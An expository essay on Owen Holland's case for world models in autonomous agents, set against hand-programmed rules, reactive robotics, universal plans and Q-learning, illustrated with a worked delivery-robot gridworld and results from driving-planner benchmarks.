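# Learning a world model to predict untried actions, versus programming or learning every case

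## The design problem and the argument for a world model

An autonomous agent is an animal, robot or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task. The designer of a robot or program can specify in advance what it should do in each situation, let it learn by trial and error how well each action works, or have it acquire a world model. A world model is an internal stand-in for the agent's surroundings that the agent uses to predict what an action would do before taking it, even an action it has never taken. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have argued for world models since at least the 1940s. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward, makes a similar distinction between "model-free" methods, which do without such a model, and "model-based" methods, which learn one and use it.

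The roboticist Owen Holland concisely described the choice in *Computation, cognition, and control*, a 2004 talk at a meeting on brain-inspired cognitive systems. His wider interest was machine consciousness, but his argument about how an agent should choose its actions does not depend on it.

### Three options and three answers

Holland starts with an "autonomous embodied agent", meaning an animal or a robot. He gives it a mission and places it in a "complex, occasionally novel, dynamic, and hostile world". He does not explain what each adjective contributes, but the implications are fairly clear. Complexity increases the number of situations the agent may meet, and novelty means that neither the agent nor its designer has met some of them before. A dynamic world changes while the agent is deciding what to do, and a hostile world makes mistakes dangerous.

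How could such an agent achieve its mission? Holland considers these possibilities:

1. The designer programs a response to every possible contingency (his word for a situation that the agent may meet and must respond to). His answer is "No".
2. The agent learns what every possible action, in every contingency, does for the mission. "No" again.
3. The agent learns enough to predict the consequences of "tried and untried actions", evaluates those consequences for their likely contribution to the mission, and selects "a relatively good course of action". Here the answer is "Maybe".

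He doesn't support either rejection with a calculation. Both are plausible for the world he describes, but how plausible depends on the number of contingencies, the time a designer needs for each, and how much is lost in each trial. He doesn't give figures for any of these.

This is an argument by elimination. If these are all the options, and programming every case and learning every case both fail, then any agent that succeeds must do so by prediction. The argument does not show that prediction succeeds, since it might be too inaccurate or too slow, so "Maybe" is the right word for the remaining option.

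Getting from prediction to a world model takes a further step. Holland allows that an agent might predict "directly - somehow", but he pursues the indirect route, in which the agent simulates its actions in the world. This requires what he calls an internal model, a structure that corresponds to a state of the world. When something that corresponds to an action operates on this structure, the agent must be able to interpret the result as the consequence of that action. The direct route deserves more attention than Holland gives it, because a system could learn to forecast how an errand will end without representing any of the steps in between. Such a system would fit the description of the third option without a simulator.

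By his modest standard, an agent that simulates and evaluates succeeds if it does better than it would have done otherwise, after accounting for the time, energy and development that simulation takes. It must be quick, but it need not calculate utility perfectly or search every possibility. He concludes that such an agent will beat a "purely reactive non-cognitive system", one that responds to what it senses and has no internal model. This holds only if the benefit of simulation outweighs the resources it uses, which will be true for some robots and missions but not others.

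### Earlier and later versions

The idea was sixty years old when Holland gave his talk. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling, and he divided prediction into three steps. A person translates some external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into external events. Machines could already carry out these steps. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output closely follows the water level. Craik uses "model" to mean a physical system that has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates and works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. It will differ in other respects, and he says that any such model is bound to break down somewhere.

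Craik argued for a model because it is economical. Shipbuilders tested the design of the *Queen Mary* on a small model in a tank because this was cheaper and more convenient than building full-size liners. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can likewise try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. This claim is weaker than Holland's and easier to defend, because it requires only that other methods be less economical than a model, not that they be impossible. Craik offered it as a hypothesis about brains, and called the anatomical and electrical evidence of his day scanty.

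Richard Dawkins applied the point to evolutionary biology in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He wrote that organisms, or "survival machines", that can simulate the future are "one jump ahead" of those that can learn only by overt trial and error. Holland quotes the passage in support of simulation.

The closest match to Holland's list is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) traces the scheme to a paper he wrote in 1974, and *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) says he developed it in his books of 1995 and 1996. The ground floor holds Darwinian creatures, whose behaviour natural selection has fixed before birth. Skinnerian creatures, one floor up, try out actions one by one and repeat whatever their built-in reinforcers reward. Dennett calls this a fine capacity "so long as you are not killed by one of your early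 errors". Popperian creatures, on the next floor, reject the worst options before acting. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this improvement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

If evolution counts as a designer, the three floors correspond to programming every case, learning every case, and predicting. Dennett adds a requirement that Holland's summary leaves implicit, which is that preselection is useful only if the actions it favours would, more often than not, turn out well in reality. The creature therefore needs an "inner environment" that holds much information about the outer one, and anyone who says a creature has one must also explain how the information got in and how it stays up to date.

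Dennett is also more favorable to programming in advance. Weaverbirds build elaborate nests and beavers build dams with what he takes to be collections of special-purpose routines, each using as little information as it needs. This kind of design relies on the environment staying the way the system needs it to be, and it works where the environment is simple and regular enough. Elsewhere it can fail. Beavers cannot bear the sound of running water, and when Wilsson (1974) played recordings of it through loudspeakers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. On this account, Holland's first "No" holds for his complex and occasionally novel world, but the answer becomes "yes" if the world is simple enough.

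The tower ranks designs but gives little help with getting from one floor to the next. Dennett (2019) conceded, in reply to a commentator, that he had "skimped" on how evolution could have turned Skinnerian creatures into Popperian ones. A roboticist can likewise know that a good inner environment would be useful without knowing how to build one.

In *Robots with internal models*, Holland and Goodman (2003) introduced themselves as engineers who would like to build a conscious machine. Their undated talk, *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, described a way to do this by starting with a simple robot, a simple mission and a simple environment, then making the environment harder and giving the robot greater powers of building and using models as it needs them. They reported a preliminary trial in which a simple robot learned to deal with its mission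 using some very simple models. Apart from its bearing on consciousness, the procedure could help measure when a robot needs a model. If a robot without one still copes at a given level of difficulty, it does not need one at that level.

*The Future of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (Holland, 2004), the published chapter that accompanies the 2004 talk, challenged fellow roboticists. Researchers in embodied AI, which studies intelligence in systems with bodies, had generally rejected internal models, as had those in behaviour-based robotics, which builds robots out of simple links between sensing and acting. Holland considered the same kind of agent, on a complex mission in a hostile and partly unknown environment, and argued that its architecture would probably contain separate but interacting models of the body and the world. *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (Holland,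 2007) started from Craik's sentence about the small-scale model and applied the same division to a human-like robot, CRONOS. The robot existed by then, but the complete system did not, so the paper proposes a design without testing the argument.

Alan Winfield's laboratory in Bristol built a working example, which he described in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014). His colleague Christian Blum gave a small e-puck robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Every half second, the simulator ran about 30 possible next actions, each over about 70 centimetres of motion, and the system then blocked those with bad consequences. Designers could define "bad" as unsafe, unethical or against a standard. Winfield calls the result an artificial Popperian creature, and it shows prediction and evaluation running in real time on a real robot, with the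 simulator on a laptop linked by Wi-Fi. However, it covers only part of Holland's third option. The simulator was existing software, so the robot did not learn how its world works, and the system only vetoed actions that an ordinary controller proposed.

### A delivery robot and the basic terms

Phrases like "every contingency" are hard to judge without an example in which the contingencies can be counted. Consider a delivery robot in a building of 100 cells, laid out in ten rows of ten and numbered row by row from 1 at the north-west corner. The building has 12 doors, each open or closed. Each door has its own switch, in a cell that may not be near the door, and no two switches share a cell. The robot has five actions. It can move one cell north, east, south or west, or it can press. Pressing in a cell with a switch opens that switch's door if closed and closes it if open, and pressing anywhere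 else does nothing. A move against a wall or a closed door leaves the robot in place. These effects are certain, and only the robot changes anything. The robot's mission is to reach a named cell.

A *state*, or situation, is everything about the agent and its surroundings at one moment that affects what happens next. For this robot, that means the cell it occupies and whether each of the 12 doors is open or closed, which gives 100 × 2¹² = 409,600 states. The state leaves out the colour of the walls, which has no effect on what the robot's moves do. It must include the doors because, if the robot tracked only its cell, the same move through the same doorway would sometimes work and sometimes fail for no reason the robot could detect.

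A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. It may be a table with 409,600 lines or a short program, and it may be written by a programmer or learned.

The *transition function*, usually written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. Every effect in this building is certain, so for each state and action, one next state has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. If the switches stuck one time in ten, pressing one would change the door with probability 0.9 and change nothing with probability 0.1.

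Now suppose the robot is in cell 35 and its mission is to reach cell 36, a storeroom immediately to the east. The only way into the storeroom is through door 7, which is between the two cells and is closed. The door's switch is in cell 45, immediately south of the robot. There are no other obstacles nearby. The shortest solution takes four actions: south, press, north, east.

*Reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action and that stands in for the mission. The robot receives 1 for the action that brings it into the named cell, where the run ends, and 0 for every other action. Quick and slow deliveries therefore earn the same reward. The *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay, makes quick deliveries worth more. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives with the fourth action is delayed by three steps, so it is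 worth 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start.

The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. When effects are certain, the value obeys a simple equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and π(s′) is the action that policy π gives for the next state s′. If the run ends at s′, the second term is zero. We calculate the values by working backwards from the storeroom. Going east through the open door is worth 1. Going north from the switch with the door already open is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, pressing the switch before that is worth 0.81, and the initial move south is worth 0.729. If the robot takes the shortest route after its first action, the five choices in cell 35 compare as follows.

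| First action | Immediate effect | Actions needed in all | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | Robot reaches the switch | 4 | 0.729 |
| East | Closed door, no change | 5 | 0.656 |
| Press | No switch here, no change | 5 | 0.656 |
| North | Robot moves away from the switch | 6 | 0.590 |
| West | Robot moves away from the switch | 6 | 0.590 |

The values depend on the policy as well as the actions. If the robot went south and then followed the rule "always go east", it would never enter the storeroom, and the value of going south would be 0.

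The best first action takes the robot away from its destination. In a passage that Dennett quotes, John Holland (a pioneer of genetic algorithms, not Owen Holland) called such moves "stage-setting". They gain nothing immediately but make a later move possible, and finding them is one of the main purposes of an internal model.

A *world model* approximates the transition function, or the part of it that matters to the mission, so that the agent can predict what its actions will do. The robot's world model could consist of a floor plan and a list that pairs 12 switches with 12 doors. When the robot simulates "south, press, north, east" in the model, it gets a sequence of predicted states: robot in cell 45, door 7 open, robot in cell 35, robot in cell 36. Such a sequence is a *rollout*, and choosing actions by comparing rollouts is *planning*. *Model-based learning* means learning a world model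 and using it to plan or to train a policy. *Model-free learning* means learning a policy or action values from experience without learning a transition function.

An *untried action* is one that the agent has not taken in the current situation, or has never taken at all. Suppose the robot has pressed the switch in cell 45 only once, when doors 1 and 2 were open. Those doors are now closed, so pressing the switch in this situation is untried. A model in which the switch operates door 7 regardless of the other doors can still predict the result, for this and every other arrangement of the doors. But it assumes that the other doors make no difference, which a single press could not have confirmed.

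Action values depend on the mission, but the transition function does not. If the next delivery goes to cell 80, the robot needs a new table of values, while the floor plan and the list of switches remain correct.

The example is easier than Holland's world in most respects. It has many situations, but the doors never move by themselves, no unfamiliar objects appear, and no mistake harms the robot. This helps programming and trial and error, and it helps prediction at least as much, because an exact model is possible here.

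### Options that the list leaves out

Holland argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on his list of options being complete. The list includes programming or learning every case, but it leaves out rules that each cover many cases. Four such rules are enough for the delivery robot's storeroom errand from either of the two cells involved, and the robot can follow them without predicting anything. In cell 35, it goes south if door 7 is closed and east if it is open. In cell 45, it presses if door 7 is closed and goes north if it is open. Each rule ignores the other 11 doors and therefore covers 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, so the four together cover 8,192.

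An agent can likewise learn a few values that cover many states. If it learns one value for "press in cell 45 while door 7 is closed" and applies it regardless of the other doors, it will act sensibly in states it has never visited, even though it has no world model. The three options include neither a handful of general rules nor a learner that generalises, so showing that exhaustive programming and exhaustive learning are hopeless does not rule out either.

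Holland's own talk includes an example of robots that have no entry for each contingency, no learned values and no model. Several robots are placed in a walled area full of similar small objects, and their task is to gather all the objects into a single pile. They follow three rules, in decreasing order of priority: turn away from another robot or the boundary; if pushing more than three objects, reverse and turn at random; otherwise go straight ahead. Holland asks what additional cognitive abilities the robots will need, then runs them without adding any. He uses the example to question whether tasks that appear to call for internal representation really do, which fits poorly with the list he presents a few slides later.

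A world model need not be learned, though the list ties the two together. Winfield's robot got its simulator from its designers, and the delivery robot could get its floor plan from the architect. Holland says that much of the brain's modelling of the world is innate. Hard-wired routines can also be combined with more flexible control. Dennett suggests that a species with such routines can deal with new problems by adding a layer of control over the old wiring, and an engineer can similarly use fixed reflexes for emergencies and a model for everything else. If nobody ever altered the building, the architect's plan would serve the robot better than anything it could learn for itself. But once someone rewires a switch without telling the robot, the plan is wrong, and the robot has to find out from experience which part to change.

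## Deciding what to write in advance

The delivery robot's builder must decide how much of the robot's behaviour to program before it starts work. The most ambitious plan is to program a response to every possible contingency. Holland ruled this out without calculating how many responses it would take, but the robot's building is small enough to do the calculation.

### How big the table gets

The most literal way to program every case is to write a table with one line per state, giving the action to take. For one target cell, the table has 409,600 lines. The best action depends on the destination, so a robot that serves all 100 cells needs 100 tables, or 40,960,000 lines. Each additional door doubles that number, because every existing line must be replaced by two, one for the new door open and one for it closed.

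A computer can easily store all 100 tables, which fit in about 15 megabytes because three bits are enough to distinguish five actions. Writing them is harder. A programmer who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 142 working days to finish one table and 57 years to finish them all. With ten more doors, both figures would be 1,024 times as large.

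A program could fill in the tables instead. It would work backwards from the target cell, checking about two million combinations of state and action for each target, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. However, somebody would first have to write down the floor plan and the list of switches for the program. That description is a world model, and the computer would work out the behaviour from it.

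All this assumes that the robot senses its whole state. If it doesn't, the right action may depend on what it saw earlier, so the table needs a line for every possible sequence of observations. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook treats this "table-driven agent" as a false start, and *The Structure of Agents (Russell Norvig)*, by Alex, summarises their estimates of its size. With |P| possible observations at each step and a lifetime of T steps, the table has |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ lines. For chess this comes to 10¹⁵⁰, while the known universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Driving needs a far larger table. A camera with 640 × 480 pixels, 24 bits of colour per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 800 billion bits in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long recordings has about 240 billion digits.

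Russell and Norvig take this as a reason to look for small programs. Engineers and schoolchildren once used huge printed tables of square roots. A five-line program for Newton's method can now compute the root of any number, without anyone listing the numbers in advance. The size of the table is therefore a good objection to programming every case only if no short program produces the same behaviour. AI researchers argued about this in the late 1980s.

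### Universal plans and the argument over their size

A classical planner takes one starting state and one goal, and returns a sequence of actions. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, described a planner that takes only the goal. It cannot assume a particular course of events, so it returns a reaction for each situation it anticipates, and the robot's surroundings determine which reactions it uses. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. If someone undoes the robot's work, the robot uses the plan's reaction to the new situation. Until then, he wrote, people had achieved reactive behaviour only by programming it by hand. His planner generated the reactions automatically from operator schemas, which are descriptions of the robot's possible actions.

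In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that universal plans would be too big. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, and used a counting argument to work out how large an electronic circuit would have to be to compute one.

Suppose the agent has n on/off sensors, every combination of readings can occur, and the readings determine what it should do. There are then 2ⁿ situations. Even if the agent only decides whether to act, each situation can have either answer, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different plans. A circuit that carries out a plan is made of gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 types of gate, and in a circuit of g gates, each input can come from any of the n sensors or g gates. Counting the choice of one output, there are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1) such circuits. If there are fewer circuits than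 plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. To have a circuit for every plan, g must therefore grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ.

The delivery robot's state fits into 19 on/off readings, seven for the cell and 12 for the doors. Ginsberg's formula gives about 16,000 gates for a single yes-or-no decision, which fits easily on a chip. With 20 more sensors, the number rises to nearly 8 billion. He argued that approximate answers don't help much, because a circuit that decides only whether to act is already this large.

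These figures describe a typical plan among all mathematically possible plans, most of which are gibberish. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) pointed out that the same argument would prove vision impossible, because vision would require a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. The argument would also rule out business data processing. Real tasks have regularities that a designer can exploit. An agent can also remember a little from one moment to the next, which Ginsberg's definition excludes.

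Chapman tested this on an example Ginsberg had chosen. The task is to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", and Ginsberg had noted that the blocks allow more than 9! (362,880) situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of lettered blocks it is shown. He ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ configurations. Its central controller has 152 gates and acts correctly in every configuration.

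Blockhead uses a handful of visual markers, which are pointers to places in the image. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, and a second on a loose block with the same letter. If there are other blocks on top of the loose block, Blockhead moves them to the table one at a time, whichever blocks they are. It then adds the loose block to the copy, moves the first marker up by one block and starts again. It stops when that marker points at empty space. Most of the 10⁵⁶ configurations differ only in ways that don't affect the next action, and Blockhead never represents those differences.

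The 152 gates don't include Blockhead's visual system, which finds blocks and reads letters. Chapman let the system read this information straight from the simulation instead of working it out from pixels. Ginsberg had already complained that Nils Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem only by adding sensors designed for it. Chapman's operations are more general than those sensors, since "find a block with this letter" and "move up one block" would be useful in many tasks. But a designer who counts only the rules will underestimate the work involved, because a compact rule often depends on a sensor that is hard to build.

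In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) later measured how much regularity helps. A world of N blocks has roughly Nᴺ states, but the size of actual universal plans grows only as N³, so doubling the number of blocks makes the plan about eight times as large. He attributed the saving to variables, which let one reaction refer to "the block on top" whichever block that is.

The delivery robot's building has a regularity of this sort. Pressing the switch of a closed door opens it, and an open door never gets in the way. The robot can therefore reach any target with two rules. If there is an open route to the target, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it presses the nearest switch it can reach that belongs to a closed door. If the errand is possible, the robot will complete it after at most 12 presses. These two rules replace all 40,960,000 lines, but the robot still needs the floor plan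 and the list of switches to apply them. It will also sometimes waste time opening doors it doesn't need.

No method can compress every problem like this. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom proved that some planning problems have no universal plan that is small, fast and complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists widely believe it does not. A plan is small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, and complete if it reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. In their proof, the agent can reach its goal only if a certain logical formula has a solution, and any successful run is fairly short. A small, fast and complete plan would therefore provide a quick way to test whether such formulas have solutions, and theorists doubt that such a test exists.

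A complete plan is easy to get if it doesn't have to be both small and fast. A giant table is fast. A planner that searches afresh at every step and outputs only the first action of the shortest solution is small but may be slow. Selman (1994) showed that small universal plans that always find the shortest solution are just as unlikely, even in the blocks world. This doesn't contradict Chapman or Schoppers, because a plan can build the correct tower without using the fewest moves.

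Ginsberg's conclusion was milder than his title, which calls universal planning an "(almost) universally bad idea". He did not dispute that designers could prepare an agent for every contingency with even a slight chance of occurring. He also admitted that his reasoning was delicate, because a computer running a planner is itself a collection of gates, so the counting argument seems to rule out planning as well. He answered this objection by appealing to the world's predictability, which Chapman also relied on.

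By the end of the exchange, the dispute was largely about how much to store. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) defended stored reactions as a way to save time by using more memory. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. An engineer can store the responses that the robot needs often or quickly, and have it compute the rest.

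### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A short program can handle an enormous number of situations if its author knows what kinds of situation there are. Chapman knew that Blockhead would meet lettered blocks in some arrangement, but he had no rule for two blocks glued together. Holland's world is "occasionally novel", and new kinds of situation cause trouble however compact the rules are.

Even familiar actions are hard to describe fully in advance. Pressing the switch in cell 45 always changes door 7 in the delivery robot's building, but in a real building it works only if the power is on, the switch is clean, nobody has locked the door, no trolley is holding it open, the motor hasn't burned out, and many other conditions hold. Nobody can list all the conditions for an action to succeed, which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called the qualification problem. His example in *Circumscription*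 (1980) was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires, among many other things, oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. A longer list wouldn't help much, because the robot would spend its time checking conditions, such as whether the motor had burned out, before every press.

Designers usually let the agent assume that nothing unusual is wrong. This is sensible, but the agent then needs a way to notice when the assumption fails. In the storeroom errand, the robot follows a rule to press the switch if it is in cell 45 and door 7 is closed. If the switch is dead, the robot will press it, see that the door is still closed, and press again until its battery runs out. A programmer can add a rule that makes the robot call for help after three presses, but only if the programmer has thought of dead switches.

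A hand-written world model containing the line "pressing in cell 45 changes door 7" leaves out the power supply just as the rule did, so it will be wrong in the same circumstances. Planning can make this worse, because a plan of several steps may depend on every prediction being right. The model's advantage is that the robot can check its predictions. If the model predicts that door 7 will be open after the press and the door is still closed, the robot has evidence that something is wrong and some idea of which line to doubt. It still has to work out whether the switch, the door or its own sensor is at fault.

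Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, says an agent would need three parts for this: one that monitors for surprises, one that diagnoses their cause and one that repairs the faulty knowledge. He imagines an underwater vehicle, built for shallow coastal water, that enters a new region. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, and near a volcanic vent it meets upward currents and chemicals that degrade its batteries. He applies the point to learned as well as hand-written knowledge, because a training set can also omit volcanic vents. Langley was proposing a research programme, and argued that researchers had studied monitoring, diagnosis and repair separately but had not combined them in one system.

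So novelty supports Holland's first "No", but it counts against any fixed body of knowledge, including a fixed world model. Novelty favours a model over a set of reactions only if the agent uses the model to detect its mistakes and can then respond to them.

### Robots that react without a model

Some roboticists thought robots should avoid incorrect world models by doing without a world model. Rodney Brooks argued for this in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He built robots in layers, each of which linked sensing to action and worked by itself. In one robot, the lowest layer prevented collisions, the next made the robot wander, and a third picked a distant place and steered the robot towards it. Higher layers could override lower ones, and if a higher layer failed, the lower ones carried on. No layer maintained a central description of the room, and the robot used its sensors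 whenever it needed to locate an obstacle.

This works well for anything the robot can sense at the moment it matters. If someone moves a chair, a stored map is wrong until the robot corrects it, while a fresh sonar reading reflects the move immediately. This approach also avoids most of the work of keeping a model up to date. Agre and Chapman made a similar argument about everyday activity in *Pengi*, and built a program that plays a video game without an explicit model of the game's world. Chapman listed what he considered the best criticisms of Pengi: it works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice, and can't detect some kinds of novelty.

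A robot can see what is there now, but not what would be there after an action. On the storeroom errand, nothing the robot can see from cell 35 favours going south. A reactive robot will go south if its designer predicted what the switch would do and wrote a rule to go there. For tasks like this, Brooks's approach moves the prediction from the robot to the designer. This works as long as the designer can foresee the necessary moves.

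The designers of the pile-making robots from Holland's talk didn't have to foresee the robots' moves. Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg reported the experiment in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks* (1994). They scattered 81 small pucks in a walled arena and released between one and five robots, which followed the three rules from the talk. Each robot had a scoop that pushed pucks along, and a switch that made it back away from its pucks when the load became too heavy, at about three pucks. The robots had no map and no memory of where the pucks were, and they could not send each other messages.

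The robots gathered all the pucks into one pile. A robot that runs into a large pile drops whatever it is carrying, because the pile resists. A robot that meets one or two stray pucks takes them away. Small groups of pucks therefore tend to disappear and large ones tend to grow, until only one is left. The robots coordinate by moving the pucks, since each change to the piles affects what the robots do next. Biologists call this stigmergy. The task took less time as the number of robots rose from one to three, but more time again with four or five, because the robots kept getting in each other's way and sometimes broke up existing piles.

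The task suited the robots in several ways. The pile could form anywhere, no single mistake did much harm, and the robots had time to drive around at random until a pile formed. The same three rules would have failed if the task had been to pile the pucks in the north-east corner, since none of them refers to a corner. For the actual task, though, the three rules were enough to handle a practically unlimited number of arrangements of the pucks.

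### Writing the model instead of the behaviour

The designer can also write the world model, which Holland's list leaves to learning, and let the agent use it to compute its behaviour. Chess programs have long done this. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, and a program can use them to predict the exact result of any legal move, including one that no one has ever played. The program doesn't have to learn how a knight moves, but it still has to search and judge the positions it reaches.

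Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, uses chess as his example of an environment that designers know completely and can program as a model from the start. He says designers also know something about the physical world, but it is too complex and dynamic to program in full. He doesn't argue for this, though it is hard to dispute as a claim about the whole physical world. However, few missions need a model of the whole physical world, and the delivery robot needs only the doors, walls and switches in its model.

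Engineers routinely write partial models. To simulate a robot arm, they enter the lengths and masses of its parts, the limits of its joints and the strength of its motors. The simulator can then use the laws of mechanics to predict movements that the arm has never made. Such models are less reliable when they depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as the friction between a rubber wheel and a dusty floor.

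Small prediction errors also add up. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Acting with Reasoning*, describes dead reckoning, in which a robot estimates its position using only its own actions and a model of their effects. If a wheel slips or is slightly the wrong size, the estimate drifts until it is useless. A robot that overestimates its wheel diameter by 1 per cent will be a metre out after 100 metres. The textbook recommends combining prediction with sensing. It adds that a model can be useful even if it is too coarse to specify every action, as a street map is for planning a route.

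A written model saves work especially when the mission changes, because the same floor plan and list of switches work for every destination. It is also easier to correct. If an electrician rewires a switch, the designer changes one line of the list, whereas the tables may be wrong in thousands of places. But the robot must search for a route each time it gets an errand.

### Hand-written planners for driving

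Driving is a harder test, because no set of rules covers everything other road users do. Dauner, Hallgarten, Geiger and colleagues won the 2023 planning contest of nuPlan, a benchmark in which planning software controls a simulated car in traffic scenes recorded on real roads. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes their method, in which the part that drove the car was hand-written.

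Their planner first finds the centre line of the lane it should follow. It assumes every other vehicle will keep its current speed and direction. It then generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions (on the centre line, a little to the left and a little to the right), and simulates the car for four seconds along each. A hand-written score penalises collisions, leaving the road and uncomfortable driving, and rewards progress. The planner follows the path with the highest score, but brakes hard if even that path would soon lead to a collision. The version that won the contest also had a neural network, which adjusted only the later part of the planned path to match human driving more closely.

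On the main set of test scenes, the hand-written planner scored 92 or 93 out of 100, depending on whether the other traffic reacted to the car. An older rule-based driver, which follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car in front without comparing candidates, scored 76 or 77. Much of the gain probably comes from simulating and scoring the candidates, though the two planners differ in other ways as well. The hand-written planner also benefited from using a score that closely resembled the benchmark's. Its model of traffic was very crude, since it assumed that everyone else carries on as before, but it was good enough to beat the learned planners of the time.

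Learned planners soon caught up. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), Zheng, Liang, Zheng and colleagues trained a planner on recorded human driving. By itself, it scored about 90 on the same scenes when the other traffic replayed its recorded movements, and 83 when the traffic reacted. With a hand-written step that adjusted and scored its proposed path, it reached 94 and 93, slightly ahead of the fully hand-written planner. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner, Beißwenger and colleagues trained a planner by trial and error in simulation, and it scored about 91 in both kinds of traffic. By 2025, hand-written and learned planners had similar scores on ordinary scenes, and the best of these results came from combining the two approaches.

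Rare situations should separate the two approaches more clearly, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) assembled a set of hard scenes by running a hand-written planner and keeping those where it did worst, which puts that planner at a disadvantage. On these scenes, their learned planner beat the hand-written one when the traffic replayed its recorded movements, but lost to it when the traffic reacted.

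Commercial developers have other reasons to prefer learning, including the labour of maintaining rules. Tesla said that in version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in 2024, a neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. Without a controlled comparison, we can't tell how much of the later improvement came from removing the rules.

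### When to write in advance

Writing the behaviour in advance is the right choice when a few rules cover the likely situations and the robot can sense whatever those rules refer to. The pile-making robots meet both conditions, and so does the delivery robot if its only errand is to the storeroom from a neighbouring cell. It helps if the builder also controls the surroundings, because painting a line on a warehouse floor is often cheaper than building a robot that doesn't need one. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) accepted that for simple tasks in carefully engineered domains, a robot may even follow a fixed program without checking that its actions worked.

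Writing a response in advance also makes sense when the robot must act quickly or when learning by trial and error would be dangerous. A robot about to hit someone has no time to compare rollouts, and its designer would not want it to learn about collisions by causing them. A fixed rule that cuts the motors avoids both problems. The rule will probably stop the robot needlessly at times, and the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

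If the missions vary but the workings of the world are known and stable, it is better to write the model in advance and let the robot plan. This approach suits a delivery robot with 100 possible destinations, provided that it can plan quickly enough and someone corrects the floor plan after building work. It also suits games with fixed rules and machines whose mechanics engineers understand well.

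Writing facts in advance makes less sense as changes become more frequent or harder for the designer to see. If electricians rewire one switch a week without telling anyone, the designer can still write the floor plan in advance, but the robot has to learn what each switch controls.

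## Deciding what to learn by trial and error

The builder can let the delivery robot try things and keep a record of what works, instead of writing its behaviour or its world model. The second option on Holland's list extends this record to every possible action in every contingency.

Such a record is a table of action values. Each entry covers only an action's consequences for the mission. For example, the robot's table might show that pressing in cell 45 is worth 0.81 without containing any information about a door.

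With 409,600 states and five actions, the table for one destination has 2,048,000 entries, and the tables for all 100 destinations have 204,800,000.

### How the table fills up

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, the best-known way to fill such a table, in 1989. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave a detailed proof that it works. After each action, the agent changes one entry:

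Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The part in square brackets is a new estimate of what the action was worth. It adds the reward r to the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, according to the current table. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. The update doesn't use the transition function, because the agent only has to see which state it ended up in.

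Suppose the robot's mission is to reach the storeroom, every entry starts at 0, and α is 0.5. After some aimless driving, the robot happens to go south, press, go north and go east into the storeroom. The first three actions bring no reward and lead to states whose values are all 0, so their entries stay at 0. The last action brings a reward of 1 and ends the run, so its entry becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

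If the robot takes the same route again, the entry for going north becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. The entry for pressing doesn't change until the third run, and the entry for going south doesn't change until the fourth. In this building, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so the robot could safely use a learning rate of 1. It would then have the exact values (1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729) after four runs, but only for one arrangement of the other 11 doors. The entries for the same four actions under the other 2,047 arrangements would still be 0.

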